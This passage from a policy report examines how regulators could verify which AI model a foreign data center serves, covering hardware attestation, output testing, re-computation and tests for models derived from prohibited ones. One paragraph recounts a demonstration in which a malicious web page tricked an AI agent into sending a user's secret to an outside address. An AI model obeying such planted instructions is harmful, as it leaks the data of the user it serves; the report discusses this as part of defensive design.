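Two studies by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rate how ready the technology is. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari judged that attestation on AI chips still needed research and development before a regulator could rely on it against a determined opponent, though systems that build on existing commercial products could be ready sooner. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari rated attestation for running models as two to three years away and signed certificates for each answer as five to ten years away. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, although a second person independently rated 7 of the 20 mechanisms in the September study.

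The companies are at different stages:

- Nvidia matters most, because its protection covers the AI chip itself. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation for the H100's generation, Hopper, and for the two later ones, Blackwell and Rubin.
- Intel's TDX technology protects a whole virtual machine and can attest to it, but only on the main processor.
- AMD has a similar technology, SEV-SNP, which Ansari's April study found less relevant because its attestation is mainly on the processor side. When AMD (2026) promoted it for AI agents in July, the company still described protection at the processor level.
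- Google and Amazon rent out protected machines. As of May, neither let customers of its main AI model service verify that a model was running in one, according to Ansari's September study.
- Microsoft's confidential AI service comes closest to what a regulator would need, but Ansari left Microsoft's cloud out of the September ratings.
- OpenAI and Anthropic had no documented confidential service in May, according to the same study. Anthropic had published a technical approach in 2025, and by November Shiina and colleagues described efforts at both companies as under way.

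The main obstacle in the near term is that companies haven't turned the technology into a service that outsiders can check. Ansari reached the same conclusion in a September study, blaming companies' product decisions more than missing technology.

Large models have also been a technical obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) found that most confidential computing was still limited to main processors and suited smaller models. That is already becoming outdated. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, so it can protect a model spread over a whole rack. Nvidia planned to offer it through partners from the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). It has since entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera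 Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft and CoreWeave. But in June, the description of a talk on Nvidia's attestation at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest to dozens of chips and switches as one system.

The example site has H100s, which are older chips. Ansari reported in an April study that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once. If that is still true for H100s, the site can't use confidential computing for its declared model, which needs at least three chips. The owner would have to ask Nvidia whether newer software has removed the limit, or else buy newer chips.

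Protection may also slow the chips down. Nvidia promises "near-native performance", but it is selling the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, every 1 percent of lost speed would cost the example site about $1.75 million a year.

### Privacy for the customer

If a tenant sets up its own protected virtual machine, neither the site's owner nor an inspector can look inside to see which model is there. The tenant can prove which model is loaded by sending a hardware report, but the technology doesn't force it to send one, so the license or rental contract has to require it.

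IFP presents confidential computing as a way to win over foreign buyers. Many governments want American AI but worry about foreign control of important systems and about who can read their data. With confidential computing, they could run sensitive work in private while an American company kept control of the overall capacity. A Malaysian ministry that refused to open its files to American inspectors might accept a report containing only a hash and a software version. It could also check for itself that its data was protected instead of trusting the provider's contract.

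This is a good argument for attestation, but it works best when an American company runs the data center. It is weaker at the example site, where the Malaysian owner runs the servers.

The argument against this approach is that the inspector can no longer see what the customer is doing. The PLA supplier from the earlier example, which rents two servers through a front company, could load an approved American open-weight model and return a valid report every ten minutes while using the model to plan cyberattacks. Neither the site's owner nor the model's developer could read its requests. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that full privacy makes it hard for providers to monitor for misuse. IFP recommends that BIS keep the right to audit supported sites, but an auditor examining these two servers would find only encrypted memory, valid reports and billing records.

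Full privacy removes useful evidence when customers rent a managed model service, but when they rent bare servers, an inspector has little evidence to lose and would learn more than before from a required report. A license for the example site could therefore allow protected virtual machines only if they report an approved hash.

Some designs are meant to give inspectors more information than a hash without exposing everything. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, published in September, runs an automated safety review on private requests and releases only a fixed set of warning signals. Each signal reveals little, but Shiina and colleagues note that repeated reviews could together reveal more.

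CORDE allows any disclosure as long as the system first records its exact contents, recipient and reason in a log the user can read. In a demonstration with invented data, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The user found the request in the log. A second agent inside the protected environment then traced the cause and sent the provider a report that left out the secret.

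BIS could use a similar agent to look for signs of military work in a tenant's requests and report only what it found. However, the tenant would see every report in the log, so a PLA supplier would know that it was under investigation. CORDE also relies on users to complain about problems in their logs, and a tenant hiding something from BIS would have no reason to complain.

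## Testing outputs to confirm which model produced them

A hardware report shows which files a server has loaded, but the example site's H100s may not be able to produce one for a model spread over several chips. An inspector can also use the model's answers as evidence, whatever chips it runs on.

There are two ways to test which model produced a site's outputs. In a behavioral test, the inspector sends prompts to the site like any customer and compares the answers with those of a reference copy of the declared model. In re-computation, the operator logs its customers' requests and answers, and a trusted party runs a random sample of them through the declared weights. Re-computation gives much stronger evidence about each answer it covers, but it requires a lot of help from the operator, while a behavioral test requires none.

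### Comparing the site with a reference copy

The simplest behavioral test is to ask the model what it is, but an operator can easily defeat this test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a hidden instruction to tell three other models that they were Meta's Llama, which was usually enough to disguise them.

Comparing ordinary answers is harder to defeat, but it takes statistics, because a model normally picks each token partly at random and gives a different answer each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a service, and as many from a reference copy of the model. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which the two had the same text. Their measure of the difference is

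D = (average matches between two service answers) + (average matches between two reference answers) − 2 × (average matches between a service answer and a reference answer)

If the service runs the declared model, D should be close to zero. The researchers considered D too large if comparing two sets of answers from the reference copy rarely produced a value that high.

In trials where the models' identities were known, one test of model outputs detected every switch between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of switches between closely related ones, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1. For subtler changes, such as compressing the model, the median detection rate was 77 percent.

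In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, though not necessarily because they had swapped models. One service's answers differed from the original Llama's as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they looked like less varied versions of Llama's answers, which could come from a change in settings.

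Fingerprinting tries to identify a model by comparing its answers with those of many known models. One tool, LLMmap, uses eight prompts to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMmap to check 24 models offered by three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and 11 matched something other than what the reseller advertised. The "GPT-5" offered by two of the resellers most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. A regulator would check the example site for the same kind of substitution, a Chinese model under an American name.

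A fingerprint is only a best guess, because the tool can identify only models for which it has reference data. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on services they had set up. LLMmap wrongly flagged services running the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions, while Gao's test wrongly flagged about 5 percent and missed 19 percent. A service can also match the right model and still perform worse than the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the right model but answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why.

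### When only some answers come from another model

An operator trying to avoid detection would send only some requests to another model. Cai and colleagues tried this against Gao's test by mixing answers from a compressed copy of a model with answers from the original. When the copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag answers from the original alone.

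Newer tests do better. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the model tends to answer the same way each time, even when wrong. The test detected all 155 attempted substitutions and wrongly rejected none of 16 honest services. In simulations, it still detected 95 percent of cases when only 15 percent of requests went to another model. It also suits closed models, because the inspector needs only ordinary access to the developer's own service for comparison. Testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of collecting the reference answers.

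The most detailed results come from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*. They run each answer through a reference copy and measure how surprising the copy finds it:

z = (surprise of this answer − average surprise expected from the model) ÷ standard deviation

An answer from the declared model should usually have a z close to zero. Honest operators also change settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Those changes shift the z of all the answers together, so the researchers first find the temperature that brings the average z back to about zero. They then count the answers whose z is still above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest changes in settings would explain.

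The researchers tested this on 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per test, the highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9 percent. They also simulated dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supplied 10 percent of the answers, the test detected it nearly every time. When it supplied 5 percent, the detection rate was between 56 and 96 percent, depending on the declared model and the length of the answers. Gao's test, adapted by the researchers to the same conditions, detected none of the 10 percent substitutions they tried it on.

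The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. At 10 percent, the detection rate was 69 percent at best, and zero in one case. This weakness matters less to the regulator, which is more concerned about DeepSeek than about an outdated version of an approved model. A larger problem is that the test usually flagged a service that disclosed adding its own hidden instructions to every request. An inspector would need to know about such instructions before accusing a provider of substituting a model.

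Behavioral tests work much less well when a model produces only a small share of the answers. If 1 percent of the example site's answers came from DeepSeek, 200 requests would return only two of them on average. Services for agents are also harder to test. According to *AgentProv* (2026), they increasingly return only a structured action, such as a command to run, which leaves less text to analyze.

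The inspector sees only the answers the site sends back. An operator that recognized the test prompts could send them to the approved model and all other prompts to DeepSeek. Using ordinary prompts from ordinary-looking accounts makes this harder, but the inspector would still learn nothing about a private service for one customer on another server. A behavioral test is an inexpensive way to support the claim that the site serves an American model, but it can't rule out that the site also serves a prohibited one.

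### Re-running logged answers

Re-computation covers real customers' answers, so the operator can't pass simply by recognizing the inspector. It could work like this at the example site:

1. The operator logs each request and answer, along with the settings it used.
2. Every hour it sends the inspector a hash of the log, so that it can't change entries later without being caught.
3. The inspector picks entries at random.
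4. A trusted party runs those entries through the declared weights and compares the results.

The log would be a manageable size. At 10 million tokens a second and 4 bytes per token, the site's answers would take up about 3.5 terabytes a day, and customers' requests would add to that.

The trusted party can feed the whole logged answer into the model at once and check which token the model would have chosen at each position. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), chips often process text three to five times as fast this way as when they generate it one token at a time.

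The log also has to explain the random choices. Most software adds random noise to the score of each possible next token and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the one with the largest (score + temperature × noise)

The noise comes from a random number generator that starts from a number called a seed. If the log includes the seed, the trusted party can recreate the noise and should get almost exactly the same tokens.

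### Why the same model gives different numbers

The match isn't always exact, because computers round numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct total is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0. A small number can disappear when a chip adds it to a very large one, so the total depends on how the chip groups and rounds the additions.

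A model does billions of these additions for every token. Usually the differences are too small to matter, but occasionally one changes which token scores highest, and that changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

The type of chip can change a model's outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests in which outputs were identical on different machines with the same type of chip and fixed software, but never identical between an A100 and an H100. A new software version can also change the outputs, since it may split up the additions differently. The batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together, can also affect how the software divides the work. It rises and falls with customer demand, which makes the results look random.

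### Matching every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) shows that these differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. When the experiments held conditions fixed, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished.

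To reproduce an answer exactly, the operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form if the operator uses one
- how it splits the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it adds one number per step. The operator doesn't have to use special settings that slow the chips down.

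An inspector with the same type of chip and the same software can repeat the calculation. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia's chips on ordinary processors, including how they order additions and round results. Its main test used parts of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For one of the model's two main kinds of processing block, the program exactly matched four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, it matched all 71 million values checked on an A100. It also reproduced a full pass through the model on short texts. The main failure was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary method that the program couldn't imitate. With 250 tokens or more, the H100 results matched too.

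Badash and colleagues independently reproduced the H100's matrix multiplications on ordinary processors, which makes the result more convincing. But the example site's model is far larger than Qwen3-4B, and Cankaya's program doesn't yet handle models in which only some of the weights are active for each token.

Exact matching uses rounding differences as evidence of which equipment the operator used. If the operator declares H100s but used L40S chips, the last digits will be wrong even if the model is right. Undeclared software changes and unreported extra requests in a batch can show up the same way. The method misses some differences, because H100 and H200 chips gave identical results, as did some neighboring batch sizes.

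The inspector also needs the sampling temperature and seed, which the list of five items leaves out. Without them, the operator could have DeepSeek write an answer, pass the text through the approved model and log the numbers that came out. Those numbers would be genuine even though the approved model hadn't chosen any of the words. The contract should also fix a rule for generating the seed so that the operator can't choose it afterwards.

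Cankaya estimates the computation needed for a model with 100 billion active parameters, the same size as the example site's. Checking 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 billion billion operations. Three server processors could do that in a day, or about 30 if imitating the chips makes the work ten times slower. Checking ten times as many exchanges, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 167 times as much work, or around 4,600 processors at the slower speed. If the inspector accepts small differences and uses one of the site's own eight-chip servers at 40 percent of its top speed, the 3,200 checks take about 20 minutes.

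### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that tolerates small differences caused by rounding. The inspector runs the approved model with the logged seed to predict each token. When the logged token differs from the prediction, the inspector measures how far its score fell below the predicted token's. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model causes many large ones. When the operator was honest, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits.

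The inspector first has to run the approved model on every type of chip that the operator may use, to measure how much its outputs normally differ between chips. Allowing more types makes the test less sensitive. In one experiment, allowing both A100 and H200 chips for one model made a slight change in sampling temperature hard to detect.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies re-computation to fine-tuning as well as inference. Its system, AFTUNE, divides a model's layers into blocks. The provider records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a protected processor at the provider's site re-runs only those. The customer learns whether the results match the recorded ones but never sees the weights.

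For fine-tuning, the method can show that the provider started from the declared model and used the agreed data, which would also help with derivative models. It slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11 to 36 percent. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider replaced the whole model for a single training step, checking 20 percent of the blocks would reveal the swap 87 percent of the time, or 98 percent with smaller blocks.

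AFTUNE is less suited to inference at the usual 16-bit precision, because the rounding differences were large enough to hide small, deliberate changes to an answer. The researchers therefore recommend at least 32 bits, which would double the memory that the example site's model needs. This weakness matters less for catching a completely different model, whose weights would not match the recorded hashes.

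For the example site, I would start with a method that accepts small differences, because the inspector then doesn't need to reproduce every detail of the site's software. DeepSeek's answers should differ from the approved model's by far more than rounding can explain. Exact matching is worth the extra effort when the inspector also suspects the operator of lying about its chips or hiding extra requests.

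### How many answers to check

Suppose that a share p of the logged answers came from another model and the inspector checks k answers at random. If the check never makes a mistake, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 percent of answers come from a model other than the one claimed, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of those answers. If the share is 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000 checks to reach the same probability.

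| Share from another model | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 percent | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 percent | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The total number of answers hardly affects the chance of detection as long as it is much larger than the sample. If the example site's answers average 600 tokens, it produces about 1.4 billion answers a day, and 3,000 checks cover roughly one in 480,000. The chance of detection also grows with each day of checks. An operator that used DeepSeek for only 0.01 percent of answers would have a good chance of going undetected for one day at 3,000 checks a day, but only a 5 percent chance of going undetected for ten.

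False alarms complicate the check. Suppose it wrongly rejects 0.1 percent of honest answers, perhaps because of unusual rounding or a mistake in the log. Then 3,000 checks of an honest site would produce three false alarms on average. If a single mismatch counted as a breach, the site's owner would have a 95 percent chance of failing.

The inspector could instead act only on seven or more mismatches. An honest site would reach seven about 3 percent of the time. But a site that used another model for 0.1 percent of its answers would average about six mismatches, three real and three false, and would reach seven only 39 percent of the time. The inspector would need about 17,000 checks to get the detection rate back to 95 percent while wrongly accusing no more than 5 percent of honest sites.

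A cheaper solution is to examine each mismatch more closely. The trusted party could repeat the calculation on the same type of chip with the same software, which should eliminate most mismatches caused by rounding. If the answer still doesn't match, the inspector can check whether it differs at one token or throughout. Some mismatches will remain even when the output came from the approved model, because hardware can fail. In the *EigenAI* tests, for example, faulty memory changed some results until the operators turned on error correction.

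### Re-running a secret model

Anyone with enough chips can re-run an open-weight model to test its outputs. If an American company keeps the weights secret, the simplest choice is to have that company run the test. It already has the weights and the chips, and it has a commercial reason to catch an operator that replaces its model with a free one. But it also has a reason to overlook problems at a large customer's site, and it would see the requests of the site's users, which a Malaysian hospital, for example, might not accept.

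A government laboratory such as CAISI would be more independent of the sale. But the developer would have to trust it with the weights, and foreign customers would have to trust it with their data.

A protected machine at the site avoids much of this, because it could receive the encrypted weights and sampled log entries and send out only the results. AFTUNE uses this approach with protected main processors, so it doesn't depend on the H100s' protection. The inspector would still have to trust the processor's maker.

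In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could replace that trust, because it lets an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an ordinary processor checked such a proof for Llama-2-70B in 46 seconds without the weights. But producing the answer and its proof took 13.9 hours, even though the proof covered only a sample of the calculation. At that speed, one machine would need nearly six months to produce proofs for 300 answers.

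### Answers that never reach the log

The operator controls the log under all of these choices. The site's owner can record answers only from services it runs itself, so tenants who rent bare servers would have to keep their own logs. In the September study, Ansari found that the tools for overseeing running models are ready only if the operator cooperates, and rated none of them adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

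A random sample can only include answers that the operator logged. If the owner of the example site ran DeepSeek on twelve of the 1,250 servers without logging its answers, the inspector could re-run every logged answer and find nothing wrong.

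## Recognizing a prohibited model under another name

The checks so far compare a model with the one its operator declared, but they don't show where the declared model came from. In the earlier case, an American company trains a Chinese model further and sells the result under its own name. If the Chinese model is DeepSeek, and Commerce accepts the product as American and lists its hash, the example site could serve it on all 10,000 chips, and every hardware report and re-run answer would match.

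The company could also compress the weights, remove some of the model's layers (called pruning), or merge the model with another by averaging their weights. Any of these steps would change the hash, and the new file need not mention DeepSeek. If the rule covers derivative models, the regulator needs a way to test whether a model was derived from a prohibited one.

### Inherited weights and imitated answers

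A derivative model starts from another model's weights. To make a distilled model, a developer collects many answers from an older model and trains a different set of weights to imitate them. Some models are both derivative and distilled. For example, DeepSeek trained its Llama-based version of R1 on answers from the full-size R1. A comparison of weights would trace that version to Llama, an American model, although much of its reasoning style came from R1, a Chinese one.

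Researchers define a model's ancestry differently. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts a distilled model as independent of the model it imitates. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, counts formal distillation as ancestry, but not ordinary training on another model's answers. A ban would have to specify whether it covers formal distillation, training on a prohibited model's answers, or both.

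Distillation is harder to prove because the new model contains none of the old model's weights. An inspector can only look for similar behavior, which may have other causes, such as two developers using the same training data or answers from the same third model. Asking a model who made it doesn't settle the question either. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which covers 48 models questioned in ten languages, 8.2 percent of the 50,700 answers named the wrong company.

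Nvidia's Nemotron models show how the two kinds of evidence can differ. Nvidia openly built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Llama and some on weights it trained itself. Chang and colleagues measured how often Qwen models appeared among each Nemotron model's closest relatives, once by behavior and once by weights:

| | By behavior | By weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's share of all models compared | 14.9% | 12.0% |
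| Share among relatives of Nemotron models built on Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Share among relatives of Nemotron models with Nvidia's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |

The models with Nvidia's own weights behaved somewhat like Qwen, but their weights were no closer to Qwen's than average. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain this pattern. The study didn't test that explanation, and each comparison included only nine or ten such models. An inspector would need Nvidia's training records to establish what happened.

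### Comparing the weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two developers who work separately end up with weights that don't closely match, even if they use the same design and data. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights still closely match its parent's.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The pairing is random if the models are independent, but if one descends from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The result is a p-value, the probability that two independent models would line up at least this well.

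The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values, while unrelated pairs had ordinary ones, such as 0.25 or 0.60. The related pairs included Llama 2 and its derivative Llemma, which had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount in Llama 2's original training.

A dishonest seller could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that pairs the units in two ways and checks whether the pairings agree. It still detected a derivative after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models. But its results are no longer exact p-values, so its false-alarm rate has to be estimated from experiments.

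Other researchers have had similar success with different measurements. The method in *AWM* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, and its calculation took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) extended this kind of test to 55 pairs that included pruned, merged and enlarged models.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared the tables of numbers that models use to represent tokens. Their method correctly classified every pair of models in a standard benchmark and linked DeepSeek's V3.1, a far larger model than most in these studies, to its predecessor. They then tried to hide a model's ancestry by adding random noise to its table. The method still recognized the model when the noise was as large as the original numbers,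 by which point the model scored close to chance on a standard exam.

Very heavy further training may be a bigger problem. *SELF* (2025) measured a distance between models that stayed below 21 for related pairs and above 34 for unrelated ones. The largest distance for a related model, 20.98, came from a version of Qwen with large-scale further training on computer code. The test still distinguished it from the unrelated models, but there were only ten of those, so a heavily retrained derivative could plausibly fall between the two ranges.

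An inspector can download the possible parent models, because the Chinese models at issue are open. Getting the suspect model's weights is harder if its developer keeps them secret. In that case, the comparison could run inside a protected machine that releases only the result, as in the attestable audit described earlier. Zhang and Goldstein's method can show that models are related but not which came first, so the inspector would also need release dates or documents to work out the order.

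### Tokenizers and architecture

A quicker check is to compare tokenizers. Qwen's tokenizer has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 pieces of text, and two developers would not produce the same list by accident. But anyone can reuse a published tokenizer or architecture in a new model. Zhang and Goldstein trained several small models from scratch with one company's architecture and another group's tokenizer. When the models started from different random numbers, the test found no relationship between their weights.

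A seller can also replace the tokenizer. Zhang and Goldstein did this to a small Qwen model, replacing its table of token numbers with a newly trained one. They found no significant match with the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but an overwhelming match after 3.3 billion. A different tokenizer is therefore very weak evidence that a model isn't derived from a prohibited one, though an identical tokenizer is still a good reason to ask questions.

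### Comparing only the answers

If the seller won't share the weights, an inspector can compare the suspect's answers with those of possible parents. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models random fragments of text and recorded the next token each one produced:

similarity = prompts on which both models gave the same token ÷ all prompts

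Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also measured the suspect's similarity to a set of control models. They flagged a model as the suspect's parent only if it was significantly more similar to the suspect than every control was.

On more than 600 small models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it was 55 percent on one set of models and below 10 percent on the other.

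*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a model's mistakes to recognize it. Unrelated models often agree on the right answer to a multiple-choice question but are less likely to choose the same unusual wrong one. The method finds 40 questions that the parent model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't, then tests the suspect model on them with the options in four different orders.

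Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma detected 87.8 percent of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. At the same false-alarm rate, Nikolić's test detected only 19.4 percent. Much of that difference came from prompt format, because many suspect models received prompts as chat messages while the parent models received them as plain text. When all the models received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8 percent and the best older method 81.6 percent.

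Even one-word answers carry some information about which model produced them. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 commercially available models for things like a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, for about $34 in total. The test could confirm a model's claimed identity with false alarms and misses both at 7.3 percent. It was much less reliable at identifying a model's family, which it got right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

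Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, and confirming any connection would require Writer's weights or records. Bruckner also found that an Nvidia model known to descend from Llama 3.3 looked closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, and concludes that heavy further training can erase the traces of ancestry from a model's answers.

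*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a more exact test, which looks for traces of the order of the parent model's training data. The parent's developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, would have to disclose at least part of that order, and the test is costly to run.

A seller who knows how a test works could also try to evade it. Zhang, Safronov and Martin acknowledge that someone could train a model to change its answers to the public questions that Stemma draws on. A regulator could make this harder by writing its own questions and keeping them secret.

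### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The analysis, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), measured how much the weights vary within each of four matrices in every layer's attention mechanism, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. This gives one number per layer for each type of matrix, and the researchers calculated how closely the two models' numbers rose and fell together across the layers.

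The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu, with 72 billion parameters, is much larger than the Qwen model. The analysis alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which means starting a large model from copies of a smaller one's parts.

Huawei denied the allegation the next day. Its research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it, The Decoder reported. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025) wrote on the news site TMTPost that its author was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

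The result warrants caution. One number per layer is very little information compared with the thousands of units that Zhu and colleagues match. Some models within the Qwen family also had correlations as high as 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than it appears. Zhang and Goldstein later found that models trained on the same data can develop similar attention patterns without sharing any weights. HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, but Huawei could have reused the code without using the weights.

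The method is better than these objections might suggest. On Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, it detected 99.2 percent of related pairs with a 1 percent false alarm rate. But the benchmark contained no models enlarged from smaller ones, the kind HonestAGI accused Huawei of making. The original analysis had checked the method on one model known to have been made this way.

The correlation justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that Huawei copied the weights. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can apply the stronger tests. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

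### A Chinese base inside an American coding tool

Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind Cursor, was built on a Chinese model. Cursor launched it in March 2026 without mentioning this. After users spotted references to Kimi, the company confirmed that the base was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot employees had also found that the two models' tokenizers were identical, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, a secondary account.

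Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model. By that figure, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as Kimi's. Relative to its parent's training, Composer 2 had about eight times as much further training as Llemma, although Llemma's is measured in tokens and Composer 2's in computing. The Llemma result therefore doesn't guarantee that a weights test would recognize a product like Composer 2.

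In this case, leftover names in the files led to an admission, so nobody needed such a test. A regulator should look for this kind of evidence first, since it takes little work to gather and is easy to explain to a court. It is less useful against a seller who has removed the names from the files.

### Screening 1,000 models

Suppose Commerce screens 1,000 models, and 20 of them are derivatives of prohibited ones. Its test detects 95 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest:

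20 × 0.95 = 19 correct flags

980 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false flags

Slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. True derivatives are rare, so even a small error rate among the other 980 models produces slightly more flags than the derivatives do. Nikolić's test had a much higher share of correct flags partly because derivatives were common in its benchmarks, making up 383 of the 531 models in the larger one.

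With Stemma's published error rates, Commerce would get about 18 correct flags and 10 false ones. But those rates are for comparing one suspect model with one possible parent. If Commerce compared each model with 50 possible parents, and the errors were independent, an unrelated model would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99^50).

If Commerce ran a weights test on the 39 flagged models and required a p-value below one in a million, it could expect almost no false flags to remain. It would still miss the one derivative that the first test missed.

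Without the weights, Commerce could run a different test that uses only the models' answers. If that test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 18 correct flags and fewer than one false flag would remain. But the mistakes may well be related, since two medical models trained on similar data, for example, could look like relatives in both tests.

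### How much proof each consequence needs

A single answers-only flag is enough for Commerce to request the name of the base model, the training records and access to the weights. Commerce should keep these requests confidential, since about half of the companies it asked would have done nothing wrong.

Refusing to approve a new model requires somewhat more evidence, such as flags from two different kinds of test, or one flag and a seller that won't provide records or weights. The seller is asking for a government benefit, so the government can reasonably expect it to document where the model came from.

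Removing a model that customers already use, or ending a contract over it, requires much stronger evidence. An admission or a document naming the parent would be enough. Otherwise, Commerce should have a weights test with a very small p-value, a second laboratory that gets the same result, and a reply from the seller. Chang and colleagues use a similar standard, requiring official documentation, verification of the weights or an authoritative outside analysis. Zhang, Safronov and Martin also warn against using Stemma's scores as the only basis for enforcement.

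For a fine or a prosecution that depends on intent, Commerce would also have to show what the accused company knew. A weights test can show that a model descends from DeepSeek, but not whether the example site's owner knew that when it bought the model under another name. Contracts, emails and download records would be better evidence of the owner's knowledge. In a distillation case, Commerce would need the training records even to show that distillation had happened.

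## Looking for computing work that was not declared

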